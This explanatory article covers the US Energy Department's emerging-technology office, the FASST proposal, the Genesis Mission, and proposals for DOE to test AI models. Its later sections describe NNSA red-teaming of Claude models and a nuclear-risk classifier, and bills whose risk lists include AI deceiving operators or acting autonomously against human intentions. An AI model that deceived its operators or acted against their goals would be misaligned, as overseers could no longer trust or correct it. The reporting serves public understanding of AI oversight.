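# The US Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies and the FASST initiative

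## What the office was and how two administrations changed it

The US Department of Energy (DOE) opened the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET), a small headquarters office, in December 2023 to coordinate its work on artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors. In 2024 the office promoted Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a proposal for DOE's laboratories to build their own large AI systems and study the risks of AI. The Trump administration renamed the office in November 2025 and put a newly created office in charge of the department's main AI program. Three debates from those two years continue, over whether the laboratories should build their own AI, whether the department should test companies' models, and whether companies should put AI data centers on department land.

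DOE was created in 1977, during that decade's energy crisis, but its origins lie in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Nuclear security still accounts for about half of the department's budget request. Its *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) requested $51.4 billion, including $25.0 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Much of the department's research happens at 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. The Office of Science oversees ten of them and the NNSA three, according to the American Institute of Physics overview *Department of Energy*. Other offices oversee the remaining four.

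Nuclear weapons work explains much of why the Department of Energy matters to AI. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories had to check the stockpile by simulation, which requires enormous computers. As of September 2025, DOE operated the three fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). CET's director, Helena Fu, gave a Senate committee other reasons in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024). She cited the particle accelerators and light sources that make DOE a leading producer of scientific data, a laboratory workforce of more than 40,000, and a computing project in which the department and chip companies together designed components of the chips that now run leading AI models. Fu was describing her own department to the people who fund it, so her praise should be discounted somewhat,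 although the machines and staff do exist.

### From one AI office to another

Before CET, DOE had made a similar attempt with its Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, created on September 5, 2019, during the first Trump administration. ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* reported that then-Secretary Rick Perry said the office would "concentrate our existing efforts". Its first director, Cheryl Ingstad, was sworn in five months later. The Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE’s Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020) described the office as the central body for developing, coordinating and applying AI across the department.

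In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave DOE duties to test AI models and directed it to set up an office to coordinate its work on critical and emerging technologies. DOE announced CET in the second week of December, with Fu as both the office's director and the department's chief AI officer, a post the order also required (Taylor 2023, *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*). Shortly afterwards, a spokesperson confirmed that DOE had dissolved the 2019 office after four years. That office's work went mainly to the Office of Science and the chief information officer, not to CET, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups*.

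Fu came from the National Security Council, where she handled technology cooperation with allies. She had earlier worked on research security at the White House science office and on international cooperation at DOE's Office of Science. Before those jobs, she worked at the US embassy in Beijing from 2012 to 2018, eventually running DOE's China office, and her degrees are in urban planning and environmental policy, according to the Department of Energy's *Helena Fu*. In The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*, she said of the technologies she oversaw, "I should not and do not profess to be an expert," and said her expertise was in getting the parts of the department to work together.

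### What a coordinating office can do

In the same interview, from January 2024, Fu said that the office would do no research of its own and that she did not expect it to regulate anyone. A strong reason for having a coordinating office emerged when the interviewer raised the number of AI projects at DOE. Fu found it hard to say how many there were, though she put the department's spending on technology that enables AI at a billion dollars a year.

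Nearly everything she described in her Senate testimony belonged to other parts of the department. The Office of Science oversaw the five quantum research centers, funded at $575 million over five years. The cybersecurity office oversaw the center where government and industry analysts track cyberattacks on the grid, and the NNSA oversaw the work on quantum computing for weapons problems. She was the only official below the department's leadership whose job was to speak for all of this work. CET could therefore tell Congress, other agencies and companies what the whole department could do in AI, and it could draft proposals, including FASST, that no single program office would have written.

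The office also had some routine power over procedure. DOE's AI Governance Board, chaired by the deputy secretary, settles AI policy disputes inside the department and makes recommendations on a joint AI budget request. CET's director was the board's secretariat, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), and so prepared the questions that came to the board and recorded its decisions. CET also helped the chief information officer's staff check the yearly inventory of DOE's own uses of AI. Preparing the board's agenda and minutes gave the director some influence, but the board need meet only once a year, and the secretariat cannot move money between programs. If the Office of Science or the NNSA disagreed with CET, CET could try to persuade them or take the matter to more senior officials.

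Congress never gave the office its own funding. The table compares what DOE requested for it, under its successive names, with what Congress enacted. Each federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Name in the request | DOE's request | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Critical and Emerging Technologies | $5 million | $0 |
| 2026 | Critical and Emerging Technology | $2 million, 6 staff | $0 |
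| 2027 | Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps | $3 million, 8 staff | Undecided in early December 2026 |

The largest of these requests, the Biden administration's $5 million, was about a ten-thousandth of what DOE wanted for the year. A zero in the last column means that the office had no line in the budget, not that it had no staff. Its salaries must have come out of other accounts, but the tables do not show which. The Department of Energy's 2026 request, *Critical and Emerging Technology*, gives a hint in its plan to support the staff with "detailees", people on loan from program offices and laboratories. Borrowing people is a quick way to staff a new office, but it leaves the office dependent on the goodwill of the programs it is supposed to coordinate, since they can ask for their people back.

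The office also had no basis in statute. An executive order is enough to start an office, but the next president can cancel the order. Section 8 of the Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill mainly about FASST, would have established the office by statute. Fu testified at a Senate hearing that September, and *Senate Hearing 118-404* includes a statement supporting the bill from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE's research budget. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

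The failure did not close CET, but it left the office without protection in law. An energy secretary has wide power to set up, merge or close offices that Congress has not itself established, and CET remained one of those. Passage would not have funded the office, because Congress authorizes programs and appropriates money for them in separate steps.

### The change of president

Donald Trump won the November 2024 election after promising to revoke Biden's AI order. Fu and Charles Yang, a policy adviser in her office, then argued publicly that the office fit the new administration's plans. Fu told Latitude Media, a news outlet covering energy technology, that the first Trump administration had created DOE's original AI office and that CET was "the growth of that prior effort". Yang was encouraged by the plan for a National Energy Council and by the choice of Chris Wright, an engineer, as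 energy secretary. Both welcomed talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a reference to the wartime program from which DOE grew.

Fu's version was a little generous about the past, because DOE had dissolved the 2019 office and sent most of its work elsewhere, but it held up rather well as a forecast. Trump revoked CET's founding order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and the office carried on without it. The new administration's first budget asked Congress for $2 million for CET. In October 2025, the department's strategy still listed CET among the DOE offices working on AI, and CET was a co-author of the plan for how DOE would comply with the Trump White House's own rules on federal use of AI. Like the previous administration's rules, these called for chief AI officers, inventories and governance boards, so DOE still needed someone to do the paperwork CET was already doing.

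A page on DOE's website in late 2025 was one sign of a return to the older model. Titled *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, it carried the name of the office that DOE had dissolved in 2023. The page announced a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory that would pool data from the 17 national laboratories, train open-source models on it and explore building a laboratory that runs its own experiments. It listed a team of four under Ritankar Das, an entrepreneur who had recently joined DOE as a chief technology officer for AI.

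This looks like a revival of the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, but it probably never became a working office. The contact details on the page were for "The Office of Placeholder". DOE's October 2025 strategy names 19 headquarters offices and other bodies with AI work under way, but not this one. The department's November 2025 reorganization plan doesn't list it either, whether as an existing office or as one to create or abolish. Most likely, a small group of new arrivals used the old name and web address for a project of their own. There were four people and a plan, but there is no sign of a budget or of a place in the department's structure.

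### Renamed, not abolished

On November 20, 2025, DOE announced a department-wide reorganization, and accounts differ on what happened to CET. In FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices*, Madison Alder noted that CET was "no longer on the org chart" and suggested that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ) might have taken some of its functions. She treated the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (OSTR) as another new addition, one that might house the department's planning reports. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, reported instead that CET "is now" OSTR. McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Holland & Knight likewise described OSTR as "previously" CET in *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart*.

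DOE's own documents contradict Alder's reading, though it was reasonable given that she was working from a chart and a press release, and she said that DOE had not answered her questions. The Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) lists OSTR among existing offices, with the note "OCET renamed" (OCET is another abbreviation for CET), and lists AIQ under a separate heading as an office to establish. The 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps*, is further evidence that OSTR is CET renamed. Its account code still contains the letters "CET", and its description of the office's main responsibility nearly matches the one in the previous year's request for CET.

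That request attributes the increase in funding to the "establishment of office", which could wrongly suggest that OSTR was new. The 2026 request used almost the same words about CET, which was by then more than a year old. In both cases, "establishment" seems to refer to the budget line.

No good source names OSTR's director or confirms Fu's current job, but she is probably still in charge. According to the 2027 request, OSTR's director is also DOE's deputy chief AI officer, and GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on October 19, 2026, lists Fu in that role. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order required agencies to use in place of AI.) However, GovCIO Media relied on her LinkedIn profile and still called her director of CET, a name that DOE had dropped eleven months earlier, so its listing may be out of date.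 CET's old web page, the Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, also still showed her as director in April 2026, but that is weak evidence because the page had not been updated with the office's new name.

In 2023, the head of the office was the department's chief AI officer. The current head holds the lower position of deputy chief AI officer, and GovCIO Media lists the chief AI officer as "Unknown".

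The division of work between the two offices is clearer on paper. OSTR kept CET's day-to-day work of coordinating across the department, the laboratories and other agencies, and supporting the rules for DOE's own use of AI. It also took on writing technology roadmaps, which set priorities and benchmarks for a field and are meant to guide later spending. FedScoop questioned whether the new structure would include biotechnology and semiconductors, two of CET's four areas. The OSTR request names only AI and quantum and covers the rest with the phrase "other critical and emerging technologies", but the last request for CET did the same, so the wording is not evidence that DOE has dropped them.

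AIQ has the operational work. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request for the office, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, makes it the program office for the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science program that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, and assigns it to support new AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. DOE asked for $1.2 billion for AIQ, 400 times the request for OSTR, though Congress had enacted nothing for either office through fiscal 2026. Their strategic roles could easily conflict, because AIQ is to provide a department-wide strategy for combining supercomputing, AI and quantum computing, while OSTR is to provide strategic guidance for all DOE research, including those three fields. The AIQ request commits the offices to working together but doesn't specify which of them decides when they disagree. If Congress grants anything like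 the sums requested, AIQ will have more influence because it will have the supercomputers.

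## Should the national laboratories build their own AI? The FASST proposal

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST in May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. That July, DOE published a roadmap for the laboratories to build the "most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" in the world, according to its *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

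Turk was describing a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Companies had trained theirs largely on text. DOE wanted to add data from its accelerators, light sources and simulations, and it divided the work into four parts: data, computing, models and applications.

Most of the figures cited for FASST come from one of its architects, Rick Stevens, who headed computing research at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens (2024) gave a DOE advisory committee a five-year sketch that reflected his own planning, not department policy.

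### From raw data to a working laboratory

Preparing the data came first. The laboratories hold hundreds of petabytes of scientific results, mostly in forms that no AI model can learn from. Staff would have to clean these and convert them into tokens, the small chunks of information that models process. Stevens's target was 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, compared with the roughly 15 trillion he gave for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He warned that falling behind schedule on the data would delay everything else.

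The second part was computing. Stevens wanted new machines for training and running AI, separate from the supercomputers that scientists already shared. FASST could otherwise "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, he told the committee, as reported in AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). (An exascale computer does a billion billion calculations a second.)

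Using the data and machines, the laboratories would train about ten models a year, each for one field. Stevens listed eleven candidates, including models for particle physics, the power grid, nuclear security and carbon management. One would process the scientific literature and coordinate the others. Research teams would then adapt the models to particular jobs, with ten applications running in fiscal 2026 and 60 by 2030.

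His materials and chemistry model shows how the parts connect. Staff would gather measurements and simulations of known compounds and turn them into tokens, which the new computers would use to train a model. A battery team would then tune that model and ask it for a compound with certain properties. Researchers call this inverse design, because it starts from the properties and works back to the material. The model would propose candidates and write instructions for robots in an automated laboratory to make and test them. The results, including failures, would go back into the data for the next round of training.

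### The case for a public system

FASST's supporters argued, first, that companies would neglect this work. Stevens said that DOE had talked to AI companies about training on its scientific data, and "they can't afford to do it". After the 2024 election, Charles Yang of CET made a narrower argument to Latitude Media. He said that industry had concentrated on language models, and that the public sector would have to combine the robots, scientific instruments and AI needed for automated experiments. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, likewise warned in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) that private firms may overlook basic science and energy-saving technology because the returns are slow.

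The laboratories also hold classified data, such as the results of nuclear weapons work, that no company can collect from the internet.

The third argument, which Fu made to senators, was that a government needs its own technical capabilities to understand and govern a technology. Fu said FASST would give it an independent way to notice when models gain important new abilities. Stevens added that regulators would need expertise that did not come from the industry they were regulating.

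All three arguments have some force, but they support different programs. The argument about neglect supports specialized models and automated laboratories. The argument from secret data supports training on secure government machines, but a laboratory could do that by buying a company's model and tuning it on site. The argument about judging other people's models supports employing staff who have trained large ones, but they probably don't need to train ten a year.

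Supporters also disagreed about who should get the results. Public Knowledge wanted DOE to release its scientific models openly, with safety tests and limits for sensitive cases. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted FASST's work to be public by default. But DOE could not openly release a model trained on weapons data. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, considered FASST arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but he warned Axios that such a model would give adversaries a single target for extracting secrets.

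### Doubts about cost, scale and purpose

In September 2024, CET asked for public comments on questions ranging from which data to prepare first to how DOE should work with industry. The office later reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). Many responses were favorable. The software trade association SIIA (2024) ranked FASST among the government's most significant AI efforts.

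Glenn Lockwood's response was much more critical. He had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, partly because he thought the department's computing plans were diverging from the direction of the technology. His new industry stood to gain if the government bought AI instead of building it, so his advice deserves somewhat less weight, but much of his argument rests on figures that others can check.

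*FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024) first compared the scale of DOE's computing with that of industry. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 54 days. Lockwood estimated that Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would have needed three to six months to do the same, with no other scientific projects running, and at least twice as long for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Stevens, who was on the other side of the argument, had also said that FASST would need a great deal of computing, and he wanted new machines for that reason. But DOE no longer had much influence over the companies that make them. Almost half of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter had come from four customers, each of which bought more than DOE's main computing programs could.

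Lockwood's best point was that DOE was unclear about what it meant by a foundation model. He wrote that officials spoke of trillion-parameter models for science but cited successes from models with a few billion parameters, some of which took only a couple of hours to train. Companies were already building very large models at a scale DOE couldn't match, he argued, and a large general model usually beat a smaller specialized one. DOE's data and scientists did give it a real advantage in building small models. He suggested that DOE use companies' models to generate training material and then train small scientific models on its own computers.

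The cost was also unclear. DOE had requested $455 million for AI projects in fiscal 2025, 53% more than it spent in 2023. Kaushik called that a starting point and said the full program would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Stevens estimated that it would need about 2,000 more staff, roughly 100 for each model. The laboratories would have had to compete with AI companies for many of them. Lockwood doubted that the culture of industry, where engineers advance by shipping products, would mix easily with that of the laboratories, where researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants.

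FASST also risked duplicating other federal work. The National Science Foundation was already leading a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. Lockwood urged DOE to align the two programs, or at least avoid sending chipmakers conflicting signals about what the government wanted to buy.

The goal of building "the most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" is hard to fail, since nobody had defined how to compare such systems or was competing to build them. The July announcement set no concrete targets, but Stevens's sketch shows that DOE could have done so. His schedule would have made the laboratories accountable to Congress for delivering three working models, ten applications and six AI hubs by the end of September 2026.

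### The bill and its missing money

When the roadmap appeared, Dabbs (2024) noted in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that FASST depended on Congress. Six days earlier, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to fund it. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It required at least eight research centers at the national laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million a year for at least five years. The bill set aside at least a tenth of the money for the centers and another tenth for training. DOE was to hire and train at least 500 researchers and develop "best-in-class" foundation models within three years.

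The bill repeated the confusion that Lockwood complained about. It defined a foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded most of the small scientific models that officials were citing as successes.

The version that Manchin's committee reported to the full U.S. Senate in November 2024 kept the program, the eight centers and the 500 researchers. It dropped the $2.4 billion, the $30 million minimum for each center and the share for training. The only money the bill still authorized was for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. Congress can still fund a program without an authorized amount, but FASST's supporters no longer had a figure they could press appropriators to meet.

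A House bill, reproduced in *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) from the AGORA database of AI legislation, would have authorized $300 million a year for six years, an eighth of the Senate bill's annual figure. It required at least two research institutes and let universities and companies compete for the money alongside the laboratories. DOE also had to avoid unnecessary duplication with the National Science Foundation. Both bills lapsed in January 2025.

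By then people inside the laboratories were already rethinking the plan. Three days after Trump took office, Adolfy Hoisie of Brookhaven National Laboratory gave a talk on the status of FASST, *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie 2025). One slide split $2.4 billion a year among the four parts, and a later version of it had a question mark in place of each amount. His outline of a "FASST 2.0" was much closer to Lockwood's position than to Turk's. It began with giving DOE scientists first-class access to leading AI models. The laboratories would then test commercial AI on their own hardest problems and use the results to decide where to invest. They had already scheduled a trial for that February, in which scientists would bring research problems to an OpenAI model.

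### What the Genesis Mission kept

Lockwood later marked his notes on FASST as historic because the Genesis Mission had replaced the initiative. The two have a lot in common, including grand claims. Genesis is building the "world's most powerful scientific platform", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

Almost all of FASST's data plan survived. The November 2025 executive order called for a secure platform combining federal scientific datasets with computing and AI models, and DOE's first awards included a shared cloud service through which the laboratories can offer their data. The plan for models for particular scientific fields also survived, under a consortium of laboratories. The order added AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, and gave automated laboratories a larger role than the 2024 announcements had.

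The treatment of applications changed most, probably for the better. Stevens had imagined hundreds of uses, while the order required DOE to name at least 20 national challenges and try to demonstrate the platform on one of them within 270 days. Outsiders can check whether DOE does this, but they can't check its headline goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade unless someone first settles how to measure it.

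Three of Stevens's eleven models covered clean energy, carbon management and climate. None of these is among the order's priority fields, which include nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. The order also has no counterpart to FASST's research on the risks of AI.

Companies now help pay for the laboratories' AI computers. In October 2025 DOE announced two AI supercomputers for Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. For Oak Ridge it announced Lux and Discovery, with the chipmaker AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, in a deal worth about $1 billion in public and private money. The companies contribute equipment and capital, and DOE hosts the machines. This partly addresses Lockwood's complaint about speed. Frontier took four years from the call for bids to its first appearance in the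 world rankings, while DOE expected Lux within months. In return, the laboratories have to share with the companies machines that they would have had to themselves under FASST.

### The money that came

Genesis has had much less from Congress than the Senate bill once promised FASST. The table sets the main sums side by side.

| Source of money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
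| Senate bill, as introduced | $2.4 billion a year for 5 years | Lapsed |
| House bill | $300 million a year for 6 years | Lapsed |
| 2025 budget law, for scientific data and models | $150 million | Enacted |
| 2025 budget law, for AI in nuclear security | $115 million | Enacted |
| First Genesis awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Awarded |
| Larger Genesis awards, October 2026 | $159 million | Awarded |
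| AIQ request for fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Undecided |
| Commitments from partners | Over $800 million | Pledged |

Adding the rows together would not give a valid total. The $320 million probably includes the $150 million, since the first awards went to the kind of work the law described. If that money is counted once, the enacted and awarded sums come to just under $600 million, a quarter of what the Senate bill would have allowed in a single year. The partners' pledges are not federal money, and some of them may pay for the same machines and projects as the awards.

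The awards from the summer of 2026 are harder to compare with FASST. In July, DOE announced that it had selected nearly 300 projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported the same day that federal agencies had together committed over $5 billion to Genesis. That is far more than FASST's supporters hoped for in a year, but it covers the whole government, and agencies can make such commitments from existing research budgets.

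The work is also divided among many projects. The October round included twelve of the larger, second-phase awards and brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) put those twelve awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each. The original Senate bill would have given each center at least $150 million over five years. Small awards let DOE try many ideas, but employing the 100 people Stevens wanted for each model would use up $13 million quickly.

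Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, has rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds from other science (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Funding was also a problem in 2024, when Stevens noted that Biden's AI order gave DOE a mandate to pursue FASST's aims but only with money it already had. The $1.2 billion request for AIQ, which also covers quantum computing, would bring Genesis to about half of FASST's proposed annual budget.

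### Would industry have done the science anyway?

The claim that companies would not develop AI for science was already doubtful in 2024. Stevens's own slides featured MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs new materials, and DOE officials cited as a success a battery material with 70% less lithium that the department had developed with Microsoft.

The case for DOE building its own AI looks weaker now. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that the quantum theory of the particles carrying the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That AI comes very close to being a model that "speaks physics", and DOE didn't have to build it. As Lockwood had predicted, a company's large general model was good at a specialist's subject.

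Proofs, though, are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check each step without an experiment. A new battery material has to be made and tested, and a model of how plutonium ages needs data that no company may see. Experiments and measurements are scarce in those fields, and DOE has a great many of both. The laboratories therefore have a good case for preparing their data, automating their experiments and training specialized models on the results, but a poor case for spending billions to build a general model of their own. Their planners seem to have recognized this by January 2025.

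## Should the Energy Department test AI models for dangerous abilities?

The laboratories' classified data gives them a reason to train specialized models, and it also helps them test models made by others. If a chatbot explains how to build part of a nuclear weapon, the company that made it can't easily tell whether the explanation is right, because the correct answer is secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as its reason for going to the NNSA. Most federal agencies have the same difficulty. Judging such an answer takes people who have both the clearance to see the facts and the training to recognize them, and many of those people work for the NNSA and its laboratories.

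That is a strong case for having DOE test models for nuclear and related risks, but people often confuse this job with two others. One is lending computers, secure facilities and staff to agencies that test for other dangers. The other is regulating AI companies by deciding whether they may release their models. Knowing what a correct weapons calculation looks like does little to qualify a department for that regulatory role.

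### What the White House asked for

The White House order of October 2023 gave DOE 270 days to plan testing tools and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI models), and told it to carry out the plan as far as its budget allowed. The tools had to cover nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats, and DOE also had to develop guardrails against those threats. The order gave DOE no power to demand models from anyone, and it assigned the Commerce Department to make companies report the results of their own safety tests.

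A national security memorandum from the White House (2024) divided the work more clearly that October. Commerce's AI Safety Institute would arrange voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that act maliciously on their own. Nuclear risks went to DOE instead, as the law firm Covington (2024) noted. The NNSA had to develop automated tests and facilities for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. It was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it as supplied and after changes that might make it more capable. Each year DOE would tell the president what it had found, whether anything needed correcting and how good its methods were. DOE would also set up a pilot project to supply expertise and facilities for classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

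DOE's deadlines fell between February and July 2025, after Trump had taken office. It is unclear whether the department met them or whether the new administration kept the memorandum in force. Progress was probably slow. In December 2025, the federal Technology Modernization Fund began a $28.4 million investment in the NNSA, partly because limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The memorandum had asked for rapid evaluation. Some of the money goes to wildfire tracking and software for radiation emergencies rather than AI.

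In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on national security testing, with itself in the chair and DOE and ten of the national laboratories among the members. They design tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but kept the task force, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST is the Commerce agency that houses CAISI.)

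CET, as a coordinating office, did none of the testing itself. That fell to NNSA staff and laboratory scientists.

### What the NNSA did with Claude

In April 2024, six months before the memorandum, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company understandably didn't disclose the results, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude could provide dangerous information.

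Anthropic has reported that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave it a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share its secrets, so the two tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

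Those figures are less impressive than they look, because they imply that only about 80 of the prompts, just over a quarter, were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could get through 80 harmless prompts without wrongly flagging any. That rate would matter more among real users, whose conversations about nuclear matters are almost all harmless. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second stage of review had to clear. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. The classifier is a useful safeguard that the company couldn't have built as well alone, but its score doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

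### Who should be in charge?

Fu told the Senate in September 2024 that DOE's work would support the AI Safety Institute, with the laboratories supplying AI resources for the institute's work on standards and governance. This arrangement addresses the worry about duplication fairly well, because the memorandum required agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, and the institute, rather than several departments, would tell a company if its model looked dangerous. But the lead tester has little power of its own. It tests what companies volunteer, and Congress has never established it by law. A bipartisan House draft would do that and give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

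The Department of Energy AI Act, the failed bill behind FASST, would have given DOE a risk program of its own. DOE would have consulted Commerce, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but run the program itself. The U.S. Senate text required it to draw up a taxonomy of risks, including the ability of AI to:

- generate information at a given level of classification
- help generate nuclear weapons information
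- help generate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security
- help generate malware and other serious cyber threats
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against an operator's goals
- act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

In committee, senators added vulnerability to hackers who compromise data and a catch-all for unforeseen risks.

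DOE has an obvious advantage on the items that involve weapons secrets. It has much less of one on deception and autonomous action, which companies and universities study openly, and none on public trust. Supporters could repeat the argument they made for FASST, that the government needs its own expertise. That is a good reason for DOE to research these behaviors, but a weaker one for a second federal testing program alongside Commerce's. The risk program also did not require companies to submit their models.

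Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold for reporting in Biden's order. An exascale computer running nonstop would need about three years to do that many. Developers of these models would have to join a DOE testing program and hand over what the energy secretary requested, which could include code, training data and the model's parameters. Nobody could release such a model, even as open source, without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

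In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress needs to get serious about oversight if Silicon Valley is right that AI could supersede human intelligence. One argument for making tests mandatory is that a company with a dangerous model has the most to lose by volunteering it.

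A developer complies with the bill by taking part in the testing program and handing over materials, so a model could do badly on every test and still go on sale. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers couldn't release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the text contains no such criteria. A slow or hostile department could still hold up a release for months, because the bill sets no time limit on testing or on the secretary's requests. Its definitions are also loose. "Loss of control" includes any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions, which would cover a customer-service chatbot that answered in the wrong language.

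DOE is also a poor choice of gatekeeper because it promotes AI. In December 2025 the NNSA sought partners in industry and academia to develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes plans for the laboratories to build models with industry. DOE needs companies' chips and models for the Genesis Mission, and as gatekeeper it would have to decide whether to hold up the same companies' products.

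The United States tried a similar arrangement with nuclear power. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it, and Congress broke up the commission largely because of that conflict. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the rest eventually became part of DOE. Hawley and Blumenthal's supporters can answer that their program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and that the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, possibly under a new agency. That would make the conflict temporary, but it would still last through years when the program mattered a great deal.

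A House bill from July 2026 would limit the testing to nuclear risks. The ATOMIC Act, introduced by Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would have the NNSA and the laboratories test whether advanced models reveal secret weapons data, help someone get nuclear material or behave deceptively in matters involving nuclear facilities. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Those companies would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and DOE would have to protect their trade secrets and report to Congress every year for seven years.

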